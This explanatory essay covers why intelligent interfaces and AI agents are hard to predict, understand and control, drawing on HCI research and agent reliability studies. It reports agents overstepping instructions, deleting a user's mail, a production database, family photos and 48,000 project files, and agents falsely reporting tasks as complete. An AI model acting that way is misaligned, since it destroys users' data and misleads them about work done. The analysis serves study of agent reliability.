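# Intelligent interfaces: why their behaviour is hard to predict, understand and control, and how their errors mislead users

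## What is an intelligent interface, and what would it mean to predict, understand and control one?

An intelligent interface is a user interface whose behaviour depends on a component that infers, predicts or decides under uncertainty. The component may infer which word a speaker said, predict which menu command a person will want next, or decide which of two hundred emails needs a reply today. Nobody can guarantee that its output is correct. A dictation program that writes "site" for "cite" may be working exactly as its makers built it, whereas a spreadsheet that adds up a column wrongly has a bug. Intelligent interfaces include menus that rearrange themselves, spam filters, chatbots and agents (AI systems that carry out several steps towards a user's goal, such as browsing, editing files or sending messages).

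Researchers have never agreed on what makes such an interface "intelligent". Völkel, Schneegass and colleagues (2020), in *What is "Intelligent" in Intelligent User Interfaces?*, collected every sentence containing "intelligent" or a related word from 1,111 papers from the field's own conference. The 1,804 sentences applied the word to 522 different things, and the descriptions clustered around automation, adaptation and interaction. A definition by uncertainty is narrower and more useful for asking why users run into trouble, because it excludes devices such as kitchen timers, which automate something but are easy to predict.

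### One email, filed three ways

To file an email by hand, the user reads the message, picks a folder and drags the message into it. The message visibly leaves the inbox, and the user can undo the move by dragging it back. According to *MailCat* (Segal and Kephart, 1999), choosing a folder and working the interface take enough effort that many people fall behind and let their mail pile up.

MailCat, which Segal and Kephart built at IBM, put three buttons above each message, each naming a folder. Its intelligent component was a text classifier, which learned from the messages already in each folder and picked the three most likely folders for the new one. Clicking a button filed the message in that folder. If none of the three was right, the user filed the message by hand as before, and the classifier updated itself from that choice. Segal and Kephart simulated the program on the mailboxes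 of six real users, who had between 14 and 66 folders. Depending on the user, the first button named the right folder for 59.8% to 81.1% of messages, and one of the three buttons did so for 80.2% to 98.1%.

The buttons save the user a good deal of work and have few drawbacks. She cannot tell which folders they will name before she opens a message, and in a hurry she may click a plausible but wrong one. Otherwise, she can dismiss a bad guess at a glance. The design has also lasted, since HCL's *Using SwiftFile* describes the same three buttons in the Notes mail program.

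Segal and Kephart chose not to let MailCat file mail without the user's click, because they wanted to avoid bad effects on users. Keeping the click let MailCat offer three guesses, whereas a program that files alone gets only one. At MailCat's rates, such a program would have misfiled between 19 and 40 of every hundred messages, and the user would have discovered each mistake only when she went looking for the message. Components have improved a great deal since, and products now do more of the filing. Microsoft lets users of its Copilot assistant in Outlook archive, move or delete mail by typing a command. Mitchell (2026), in *Microsoft adds agentic Copilot tools to Outlook inbox*, reported that by April 2026 Copilot could also triage mail before the user asked.

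The gain from full delegation can be large. The technology writer M.G. Siegler used to spend more time managing email than answering it. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes handing that work to three assistants, Meta Muse, ChatGPT Dots and Claude Duet, which tell him each morning what needs his attention. At first he also checked the inbox himself, but a few months later he was content to leave it to them. He still refuses the replies they draft, because he wants to know what goes out in his name. When the assistants flag a message that doesn't matter (a false positive), he loses only a moment. But he no longer sees the messages they pass over, so he may never hear of an important one they miss (a false negative), and his good opinion of them now rests mainly on the errors he can see.

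The consequences can also be much worse than a missed message. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting. By her account, quoted in Fortune (2026), the agent rapidly deleted mail from her inbox, and she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. She explained that the agent had lost the instruction when it compressed its record of the conversation (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*).

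### Predicting, understanding, controlling

Someone who files by hand can predict each move, explain why it happened and undo it. These abilities are separate, and each needs its own test.

Predictability is how well a user can foresee what the system will do, or how well it will do a task. Researchers can measure it by stopping the system just before it acts, asking the user what will happen, and counting how often she is right. *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents* (Jameson, 2008) distinguishes three kinds: foreseeing the exact layout and response, foreseeing success at a particular subtask, and knowing how competent the system is overall. A user who cannot predict which folder her next email will go to may still know that the filer handles newsletters well and her lawyer's emails badly, which is often enough to decide what to delegate. A practised menu user needs the first kind, because she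 reaches for commands without looking and even a small change can disrupt the habit.

Understandability, which Jameson calls comprehensibility, is how well a user can say why the system did what it did. An evaluator can test it by asking her for the reason and checking her answer against the real cause. For example, the evaluator can ask what change to the message would have sent it elsewhere, then test that change. Asking people whether they feel they understand measures only their perceived understanding. Good predictions and good explanations both draw on the user's mental model, her working idea of how the system behaves and when it errs.

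Controllability is how far a user can start, steer, stop, correct or reverse what the system does. To test it, an evaluator gives the user a goal, such as recovering a misfiled message or permanently keeping one sender's mail out of the archive, and records whether the user achieves it, how long it takes and what damage remains. Results on these two tasks can differ considerably, because a user may be able to overrule every suggestion but have no way to change the behaviour that produces them.

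A system can be predictable, understandable or controllable without being all three. Microsoft's Smart Menus hid commands that the user seldom chose, and moved a hidden command into the main menu once she picked it. Jameson (2009) points out in *Understanding and Dealing With Usability Side Effects of Intelligent Processing* that she could predict this move with certainty but could not prevent it. Jameson also notes that a person who dictates "site" cannot be sure whether "site", "cite" or "sight" will appear. She can, however, retype a wrong word in a second or two. The music service Pandora could give a reason for playing a song, such as its leisurely tempo and sparse piano solo, to a listener who had no idea what would come next. Yue got an explanation, but too late to help her stop anything. People also learn to predict a system without any explanation, by noticing over some weeks which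 jobs it does well.

Not everyone needs to predict, understand and control an interface all the time. People who type a query into a search engine cannot predict the results, but they rarely mind unless they are trying to find a page they saw yesterday.

Smart Menus are an adaptive interface, meaning one that changes itself. Users change an adaptable interface themselves, for instance by choosing which commands a menu shows. Experimenters have since compared both kinds with menus that never change.

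### Direct manipulation

Direct manipulation is a style of interface designed to be easy to predict, understand and control. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, named it in 1982. His paper *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* gives three principles. First, the objects and actions of interest stay visible. Second, the user acts on them physically or presses labelled buttons instead of writing commands in a special syntax. Third, each operation is quick, small and reversible, and its effect is visible immediately. Dragging an email into a folder follows all three principles.

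His laboratory's FilmFinder shows how the principles work together. It plotted 1,500 films as coloured points, with year on the horizontal axis and popularity on the vertical. As the user moved the slider for length, films that were too long vanished within a tenth of a second. Once fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared. The same movement always had the same effect, so she could predict it. She saw films vanish as she moved the slider, so she knew why they had gone, and she could bring them back by moving it back.

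FilmFinder could offer these guarantees because it did not infer what she wanted. For the same reason, it could never suggest a film she had not thought to look for, and it did no work while she was away.

### The debate of 1997

Pattie Maes, who directed the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory, thought this limit would be decisive. She and Shneiderman debated it at two conferences in early 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts.

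Shneiderman's best argument is that when an interface changes by itself, even once, the user has to stop and see what happened. She then has reason to worry, because she may be unable to predict the next change, understand the last one or undo it. Asking her permission first helps, but it interrupts her. On this view, a component that is right most of the time can still take up more attention than it saves. Shneiderman called responsibility the central issue. He argued that people accept responsibility for what they controlled, and that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents makes it easy to treat the computer as responsible instead.

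An accident at the debate illustrated this. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. An acquaintance was using that camera to photograph the debate, and almost every picture came out blurred. The camera focused on a narrow central area, and the photographer had let that area fall on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman divided the blame among himself (he had given no instructions), the photographer and perhaps the manufacturer.

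His general evidence that people avoid unpredictable systems was weaker. He pointed to pilots who switch off automatic controls and to video recorder owners who doubt they can program their machines. But a video recorder does not make inferences, so if its owners could not foresee what it would do, the fault lay in ordinary interface design.

Maes replied that there is work people do not want to do at all. Even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she said, she would still take it to a mechanic. Better sliders or displays would not answer this argument, so it is stronger than her other claim, that untrained users could not cope with a vast and changing web by direct manipulation. In her written statement in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), she wrote that direct manipulation would give way to "some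 form of delegation". In the published debate she was milder and called the two complementary, saying that an agent needs a good ordinary interface beside it and that users must be able to bypass the agent.

Comparing an agent to a mechanic flatters the agent, though, because a car's owner finds out on the drive home whether the engine runs, and she knows which garage to go back to. An inbox gives no such sign when an agent archives the wrong message. Maes did see that errors were the difficulty. When someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, she answered that she had picked applications where a mistake, such as a dull web page, does little harm, because an agent that is always right would be very hard to build.

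Much of the disagreement depends on that answer. Maes has the stronger argument when an error takes only a glance to deal with. But Shneiderman's demands look like the minimum when an error deletes something or the user may never notice it. Agents with access to a whole mailbox go beyond the low-stakes tasks that Maes chose.

Shneiderman and Maes each accepted part of the other's position. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", that adaptive algorithms might run below the surface as long as the surface stayed predictable, just as an engine adjusts to the temperature while the pedal works as before. Maes wanted users to understand their agents and never feel out of control. She also imagined a FilmFinder in which an agent highlighted promising regions of the display. Two years later, Eric Horvitz set out principles for combining the two approaches.

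Shneiderman's two levels do not fit every case. The engine adapts to keep the effect of the pedal constant, but an email filer's guess decides whether a message goes to Taxes or to Trash, and that matters to the user whatever the surface looks like. Maes's wording also has a gap, since a person can feel in control of a program she cannot stop.

Henry Lieberman, who had built one of the browsing agents that Maes described, later criticised the use of predictability as a standard for interfaces. He argued that ordinary software was already hard to predict. For example, users can't say exactly where a picture will land when they insert it into a Word document. Predictability goes along with ease of use in simple interfaces, but he thought reasonable behaviour was a better test for complex ones. He also expected that learning and knowledge of the task might make software both more predictable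 and easier to use.

He is right that users tolerate plenty of unpredictability. But the user can see the misplaced picture and remove it with one keystroke, so she keeps control even though she didn't predict the result. Reasonableness is also an awkward standard for judging errors. A filer that puts the lawyer's invoice under Receipts has behaved reasonably, but the user is less likely to notice the mistake than if it had put the invoice under Holidays.

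Jameson's 2009 article offers a way to examine such problems one at a time, without arguing for or against intelligence in general. He treats them as side effects, like those of a medicine, and asks what causes each one, what consequences it has for the user, how these change over time, and what might prevent it. Suppose that a spoken booking system interprets a request for a flight to Oakland, California, as one for Auckland, New Zealand. The cause is that the system's processing cannot guarantee a correct interpretation. If the system checks with the traveller before booking, she can correct it. If she notices after the booking, the harm depends on how hard it is to cancel, and if she does not notice in time, the harm has no upper limit. Over time the system may improve and she may get quicker at catching mistakes, but she may give up before either happens. Designers can prevent the harm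 by removing one of the conditions that lead to it, for example by having the system check before it books. Jameson analyses nine classes of side effect in this way. Poor predictability and comprehensibility together form one class, and imperfect performance is another. He recommends that designers first ask what harm, if any, a lack of predictability does in their particular system, and then focus on that harm.

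## How do errors arise in the intelligent component?

An intelligent system can go wrong at any stage of handling a request. When a traveller in a noisy café tells an agent, "Book me a flight to Oakland for Friday's meeting, and use my points," the agent has to sense her words, interpret them, infer her goal, plan the steps, carry them out and report the result.

| Stage | Example of an error |
|---|---|
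| Sensing | A coffee grinder drowns out "Friday's", so the recording does not contain the day. |
| Interpreting | The recording is clear, but the system takes "Oakland" for "Auckland". |
| Inferring the goal | The system gets every word right and books the cheapest Friday flight, which lands after the meeting. |
| Planning | The system plans to buy the ticket first and apply the points later, but the airline accepts points only at checkout. |
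| Acting | The list of flights shifts while it loads, and the click lands on the evening flight instead of the morning one. |
| Reporting | The system tells her that she paid with points, although the airline charged her card. |

Studies that classify the failures of real agents report similar errors. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) lists actions taken before a page has finished loading, and *OSReward* (2026) lists misread text and overlooked error messages. *OSReward* also lists memory errors, in which an agent loses information it found earlier and then contradicts or repeats its own work. The reporting errors in *Fara-1.5* (2026) include an agent claiming to have done something when the evidence shows otherwise.

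The user's goal is often missing from the input. *RADAR*, by Freed, Carbonell and colleagues, describes an email assistant of the same name, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and SRI International built in the 2000s to find the tasks in a user's mail. An email announcing that visitors will arrive on Tuesday creates work for the person who allocates meeting rooms, but may create none for someone who only wants to attend. The text is the same for both, so RADAR had to learn separately for each user what counted as a task.

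It can be hard to tell from the outside which stage failed, because different failures can produce the same behaviour. For example, an agent might click the same dead button five times. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats this as a planning failure if the agent cannot come up with another approach, and as a checking failure if the agent has a workable plan but does not register that the click had no effect.

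### Ambiguous input

The words "site", "cite" and "sight" sound identical, so even a perfect recording does not show which one the speaker meant. A dictation system has to choose from the surrounding words. This usually works, but "the site was impressive" and "the sight was impressive" both make sense. If speakers mean "site" in seven such sentences out of ten, the system will make the fewest errors by always writing "site", and it will still be wrong in three. No programmer can fix this, because the input does not contain the information needed to tell the two words apart.

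In Jameson's example of a flight to Oakland booked to Auckland, the harm depends on whether the traveller notices the error before the booking, after it or never. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of harm. If a system confuses the two cities in five bookings out of a hundred but has the traveller confirm each booking, she has to correct it five times. A system that confuses them only once in a hundred but books without asking could cost her a ticket to New Zealand. The confirmation has to expose the mistake, though. "Auckland" read aloud sounds so much like "Oakland" that she would probably say yes. She would be more likely to object to "New Zealand" or to a thirteen-hour flight.

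### False positives and false negatives

RADAR's email classifier looked for eight types of task, such as correcting someone's details on a website. It weighed the evidence for each type separately and added a label when the evidence was strong enough. It could therefore add wrong labels (false positives) and miss tasks (false negatives).

The confidence threshold is the score a message must reach before the classifier labels it as a task. Suppose the classifier gives "Please correct my phone number" a score of 0.95, an advertisement for conference furniture 0.7, and "The projector in our room seems to have gone" 0.6. Only the phone number and projector messages contain real tasks. With the threshold at 0.8, the classifier labels the phone number message but misses the projector one. At 0.5, it labels both, but also the advertisement. No threshold sorts all three correctly, because the advertisement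 scores higher than the projector message. Moving the threshold therefore reduces either missed tasks or false labels at the expense of the other. To reduce both, the designers would need a classifier that more reliably scores real tasks above other messages.

Faulring, Mohnkern and colleagues (2009), in *The Design and Evaluation of User Interfaces*, report how this worked out in RADAR. Test participants took over the inbox and the planning of a fictional conference from an organiser who had fallen ill. The inbox held 123 emails, which should have received 102 task labels in total. The classifier found 47 of these labels and added 6 wrong ones. Its precision (the share of its labels that were right) was therefore 89%, but its recall (the share of the correct labels that it found) was only 46%.

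The classifier missed more than half the tasks because Faulring and colleagues had deliberately set a high threshold to limit false positives. The participants were new to the job and might not have recognised a wrong label, so false positives could have confused them and wasted their time. Faulring and colleagues thought that a lower threshold might work better for experienced users, who can dismiss a wrong label quickly. Designers can calculate the best setting if they know how much harm each kind of error does.

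Freed and colleagues give a similar reason why RADAR's form-filling component is cautious. Approving a correct suggestion takes the user very little effort, and repairing a wrong one takes much more. If the component misses a suggestion, she does the same amount of work as she would have done without the assistant.

This last point holds only if she still reads her mail. RADAR made that easy by listing unlabelled emails below the tasks, with a separate table for messages that probably contained a task of unclear type. Someone who has handed over the whole inbox, as Siegler did, has no such fallback, and a false negative can leave him far worse off than having no assistant.

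RADAR helped people plan a conference despite its misses. Participants with the full system averaged 0.754 for planning quality on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.550 for those whose version had learned nothing. The full system also filled in forms and suggested an order for the work, so the classifier accounts for only part of the improvement.

A single accuracy figure can hide these errors. In an earlier test, the classifier was at least 90% accurate for every task type, but it averaged only 0.67 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Most emails contain no task of any given type, so a classifier that never labelled anything would also be right most of the time.

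### Assumptions and wrong pictures

RADAR's classifier read one message at a time, and users could check its labels. An agent, by contrast, has to fill in whatever the request leaves out and then acts on those assumptions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy oat milk, but the shop has none, so the agent buys soy milk. Many people would accept this, but someone with a soy allergy would not. *Fara-1.5* counts such a swap as an error when the agent makes it without telling the user, who then doesn't know there was a choice to make.

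Assumptions about what a command will do can be more dangerous. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company founder lifeof_jer, describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds with one command to the hosting provider. Tom's Guide took its headline, *'I guessed instead of verifying'*, from the agent's later account of the deletion. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but a check before the command would have taken little effort compared with the loss.

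An agent can also understand the request correctly but be wrong about the environment. The developer Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks, to organise his wife's desktop. According to Futurism, its script deleted a folder that the agent had mistaken for a separate, empty one. The folder held the family's photographs, going back nearly two decades.

Agents are prone to this because they see little at once. A screenshot shows only part of a computer's state, as Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUA-Recovery*, and most agents keep only the latest screenshots. The limit in the paper's tests was twenty. An agent may write a wrong number into a spreadsheet, lose the screenshot that would have revealed the mistake, and keep using the number in later steps.

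### How errors accumulate

Suppose that each step of a task succeeds 98% of the time and that the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chances of another. Two steps then both succeed with probability 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. For fifty steps the figure is 0.98 multiplied by itself fifty times:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

An agent that almost never fails at a single step would finish the task without an error only about 36% of the time. A success rate of 99% per step would raise this to 61%, and 99.9% would raise it to 95%.

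Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same model to estimate how long a task an agent can complete. If p is the chance of success at each step, the chance of completing every step without error falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent with 98% success per step has an even chance of completing 34 steps without error. At 99%, the number rises to 69, and at 99.9% to nearly 700. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can complete, so an improvement too small to notice in a short exchange can make a large difference in a long one.

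However, the steps in a real task are not independent. An agent that misunderstands the request at the start gets dozens of later steps wrong, while one that understands the request and knows the website tends to get them right. For a given success rate per step, this clustering raises the chance of a flawless run. In the extreme case, an agent might complete 98 tasks out of 100 perfectly and get every step wrong in the other two. Its success rate per step would still be 98%, but it would finish 98% of its tasks instead of the 36% expected if steps were independent.

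Earlier errors can also cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a list of common words, each paired with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first addition right. But even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, when answering without written reasoning, were more likely than not to make at least one error within fifteen turns.

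The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model was wrong at turn 100. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue text in the way it has been going, so earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. This effect cannot cause the first error in a run, but it makes recovery harder after one.

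Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect. In a separate test, models had to do all the additions in one go, and GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy. So in 2025 a model could already carry out long chains of simple steps, at least when it was given the plan.

Self-correction also raises an agent's chance of completing a long task. If an agent repairs half of its errors before they do harm, its effective success rate per step rises from 98% to 99%, and its chance of completing fifty steps rises from 36% to 61%. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the chance is about 90%.

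Hu and colleagues measured how well agents notice and recover from errors in long tasks across several desktop programs. They collected 619 failed runs by six agents, identified the step where each went wrong, and had an agent take over between 0 and 25 steps later without telling it about the error. Across all agents and delays, agents noticed at most 44.0% of the errors. They completed the task in at least one of three attempts in at most 25.5% of cases.

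These figures probably understate self-correction in general. The test contains only failed runs, and Hu and colleagues traced each failure to the earliest harmful action that the agent had not undone, so mistakes that an agent fixed straight away do not count. The results do show that uncorrected errors are hard to find. Of those examined, 78.1% came to light three or more steps after the cause, and the median delay was 17 steps. In one run, a user asked for his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The model Kimi-K3 failed to open his order history at step 3, carried on, and at step 43 reported that the order was complete.

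An attempted repair can also do more damage than the original mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that, while trying to undo an error in a backup, mistook the user's home directory for the temporary copy and deleted it.

Current agents are nevertheless far more reliable than the 98% per action in the example. A typical task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, takes more than 300 actions. At 98% per action, an agent would complete about one such task in 400 if its errors were independent and it never repaired them. By September 2026 the best agent completed 44.3% of the tasks. It earned 77.7% of the available partial credit, so many of the tasks it failed were mostly done. This can mislead users, because a nearly finished task can look finished.

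Most of the remaining errors come from bad decisions rather than inaccurate clicks. Hu and colleagues traced 57.3% of failures to planning and perception, such as choosing records from the wrong year. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes about two-thirds of failures to gaps in knowledge or planning, or to declaring success without checking. It attributes only 11.9% to picking out the wrong thing on the screen and 7.0% to misunderstanding the task.

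The mix of errors depends heavily on the test. In the ordinary computer-use setting of *EgoUseBench* (2026), 90.2% of failures were failures to match the user's description to a suitable item on a website. In its online setting, the main weakness of two of the four models was settling on an item before it was clear which one the user meant, or pursuing the old target after the request had changed. Such errors made up 45.7% of those two models' failures.

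### The deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer described on Reddit how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted most of his project. He was repairing software that analysed historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he had told the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test its corrections on the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. The first ten of the eleven repair jobs went well.

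The agent's last job was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy of the project used for testing. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first (Antipov, 2026, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*). That copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The script followed these links to the developer's working files and erased them.

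The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and the other 48,218 were the developer's working files. The script also damaged the local store of Git, the program that keeps a project's earlier versions. Git could still list thousands of file names, but it no longer had their contents. By the time the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, the script had finished. He had no up-to-date copy elsewhere, for which other Reddit users criticised him.

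Most of the stages had gone well. The agent had the right goal, its plan to delete the old copy before making a new one was sensible, and it reported promptly and honestly. But it misunderstood its environment, assuming that everything that appeared inside the mirror belonged to the mirror. The failure came from this single assumption rather than from small errors accumulating over many steps. The assumption went into a script, which applied it 48,218 times before anyone could step in.

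The developer had foreseen the danger and forbidden it, but his instruction was only text for the agent to interpret. A sandbox, which restricts the files an agent's commands can reach, could have stopped the script regardless of what the agent assumed. Antipov notes that Claude Code has a built-in sandbox, but that it does not work on Windows without an additional Linux layer.

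## Why is its behaviour hard to predict and understand?

The agent had finished ten repair jobs for the developer without trouble before it deleted his 48,000 files, so he had good reason to think it competent at that kind of work. But he had no way to foresee that its next script would follow links out of the test copy and into his own folders.

Jameson's 2009 article distinguishes two kinds of predictability: foreseeing what the system will do in a particular situation, and judging how well it can do a particular task.

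A user needs to predict what an interface will do when her next action depends on it. In a sketching program that turns rough strokes into neat shapes, she wants to know what a stroke will become before she draws it. If the result surprises her, she wants to know why, so that she can avoid it next time. She has less need to predict a search engine's results because, as Jameson points out, an unexpected but relevant result is a pleasant surprise.

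Unexpected results matter less in search because a user can usually see whether a result is any good. If she asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give her child, she may not be able to tell whether an unexpected answer is excellent or dangerous, so she needs to know how competent the chatbot is at questions about doses. She needs similar knowledge for any task that she hands over and does not intend to check.

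### No simple rule

Microsoft's Smart Menus followed a simple rule, which was to hide the commands that the user seldom chose. MailCat's classifier had no rule that simple. If a user's accountant emails her about a train fare, some words in the message are typical of her Taxes folder and others of her Travel folder. The program's first guess at the right folder depends on all the mail she has filed in both, and one more sentence from the accountant could change it. The calculation has far too many steps for her to do in her head, even though nothing in it is secret or random.

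Eiband (2019), in *Supporting Users in Understanding Intelligent Everyday Systems*, borrows a definition of complex systems from cognitive science. In such systems, many variables change over time and influence one another in ways the user cannot see. One of Eiband's examples is a fitness app that draws up a training plan from the user's profile, her past performance, other people's data and an estimate of her fitness. If Thursday's session is harder than usual, she cannot tell whether the app is responding to her good performance on Tuesday or to something it learned from other users. Her goal, to "get fitter", is also too vague to determine what Thursday's session should contain, so she may not know whether the app has made a mistake.

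People can often manage without knowing the rule behind a system's behaviour by noticing patterns, such as a dictation program often getting surnames wrong. The other causes of unpredictability are more harmful because they hide such patterns or make them outdated.

### Learning on both sides

With ordinary software, only the user learns. Many intelligent systems learn too, so she is studying something that changes as she studies it.

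MailCat updated its classifier whenever the user filed a message. Suppose a user has learned that the left-hand button files invoices correctly, and then spends a month filing builders' invoices under House. The program may then offer House first for other invoices too. Her own choices caused the change, but if she clicks the left-hand button out of habit, she will misfile the next bill from her dentist.

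Adaptation can also make a system easier to predict. Jameson notes that when a system performs well, it surprises users less and they have less need to foresee the details. Whether adaptation helps overall depends partly on how the user works. Users who read the three buttons before clicking benefit from better guesses, but those who click without looking would prefer the buttons to stay where they are. Experimenters have tested how much accuracy is worth giving up for that stability.

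### The same request, a different result

A chatbot or agent can respond differently to the same words on the same day. Language models usually pick each word partly at random from the likely candidates. Developers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. Even then, results can vary because computers round off long decimals, and the rounding depends on the order in which a busy server adds the numbers. A tiny difference can change one word, which can change an agent's next web search, after which the two runs may have little in common.

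*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund request in three of five attempts and refuses the identical request in the other two. If it approves requests like this at the same rate in general, two customers with the same case will get different decisions 48% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues measure such behaviour by running each task several times and calculating p, the share of runs that succeed. The task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's overall score is the average across tasks.

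| Share of runs that succeed | Calculation | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | (0 − 1)² | 1 |
| 50% | (1 − 1)² | 0 |
| 60% | (1.2 − 1)² | 0.04 |
| 80% | (1.6 − 1)² | 0.36 |
| 90% | (1.8 − 1)² | 0.64 |
| 100% | (2 − 1)² | 1 |

An agent that always fails a task scores as high for consistency as one that always succeeds, because the user can rely on either result. Two agents can therefore both succeed on 60% of attempts and have very different scores. An agent that always solves the same six tasks out of ten and never solves the other four scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of solving each task scores 0.04. Users can learn which six tasks to give the first agent, but the second has no such pattern to learn, and even a perfect forecaster would mispredict four in ten of its attempts.

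Inconsistency also makes the system harder to understand. When an agent fails, people tend to reword the request and try again. If the second attempt works, they credit the new wording. But if the agent solves that task half the time, repeating the original request would also have worked half the time. Users can pick up many superstitions about wording this way, because each one seems to be confirmed by a success.

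### How consistent are current agents?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, work with files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 from τ-bench, in which agents handle customer service for an airline. They left out the other 24 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier work had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

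Consistency was low for all the models, and agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another run. Newer models did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a problem. Agents tended to use a similar mix of actions each time but in a different order. Their costs also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

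These scores probably overstate the agents' consistency. With only five runs, chance makes some tasks look more consistent than they are. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. Setting the temperature to zero also removes variation that ordinary users would see.

A user could cope with inconsistency if the agent warned her when a result was doubtful. Rabanser and colleagues therefore had each agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task, and used three measures to compare the ratings with the results:

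- Calibration measures whether confidence matches the success rate, so that tasks with a rating of 80 succeed about 80% of the time.
- Discrimination measures how often a task that succeeded has a higher rating than one that failed. Ratings given at random would score 0.5.
- The Brier score, which combines the two, is 1 minus the average squared gap between the confidence, as a fraction, and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

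An agent's confidence ratings can be well calibrated and still not help the user find its errors. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and rates its confidence at 80% on every one. Its calibration is perfect and its Brier score is a respectable 0.84, but the user can't tell which 20 results to check. She needs ratings that separate successes from failures, and these score only 0.5 on discrimination, which is no better than chance.

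Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, although agents remained overconfident on the airline tasks. Discrimination had improved much less. On the airline tasks, most models' ratings were no better than chance for identifying which results to trust, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models could identify these results to some extent, but newer models were generally no better at it than older ones, and a few were worse.

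Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" for a group of measures that test whether an agent can recognise its own failures after the event. They did not ask what users expected an agent to do, so their study doesn't show how well people can learn to predict its behaviour themselves.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. They accept the objection that perfect accuracy would solve the problem by itself, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in reliability. Under the formula, an agent that is right on 99% of attempts must have an average consistency of at least about 0.96, however its failures are spread, but an agent that is right on 60% could have almost any consistency.

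Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite Rabanser and colleagues and agree that average accuracy cannot establish reliability, but they did not retest the agents. The original study covers two sets of tasks, with one kind of agent software for each. The newest models it covers include GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but not Claude Fable 5 or Opus 5. Anyone comparing figures should use the published version, because an earlier draft contained an error in how consistency was calculated.

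### Hidden context

An intelligent interface may respond differently to the same request when conditions change. A speech recogniser that works well in the study may fail in the kitchen when the extractor fan is on, although the user can at least hear the noise. Jameson lists noise and lighting among the conditions that make even a system's general level of competence hard to judge.

Agents' behaviour depends on conditions that are much harder to notice. Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction when it compressed its record of the conversation, although her request had not changed. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure, which a language model then presents as current. A technician follows it and does the wrong thing. He would have received the right advice if someone had removed the old document, but he has no reason to suspect it exists.

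Some hidden changes make little difference. Rabanser and colleagues altered the format of dates, the names of fields and the order in which data arrived, and most agents coped well. These changes left the information itself intact, whereas Yue's lost instruction and the technician's old procedure altered it.

### Uneven competence

People judge competence by analogy. A customer assumes that a human travel agent who can book a flight for "Friday morning" can also book one for "Friday AM", but an AI agent that can handle the first phrase may fail on the second.

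Rabanser and colleagues gave the agents five rewordings of each task, all with the same meaning. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on reworded airline requests, but several did markedly worse on reworded GAIA tasks. One likely reason is that an airline agent has only a few actions to choose from, so it often makes the same booking even if it slightly misreads the request. On the open web, a slight misreading can lead to a different search and then to a different answer.

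Most of the same agents recovered from technical faults when the researchers made tools fail or return errors with a probability of 20%. Many people would expect the reverse, that a failed connection would stop an agent and a change of phrase would make no difference. Someone who watched an agent recover from three server errors would probably overestimate how well it handles instructions.

Users correct such impressions slowly when failures are rare. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 20 chance of failing each time it attempts one kind of task, independent of its other attempts. The chance that a user sees 20 successes in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so more than a third of users would have seen no failures if they decided to stop checking at that point.

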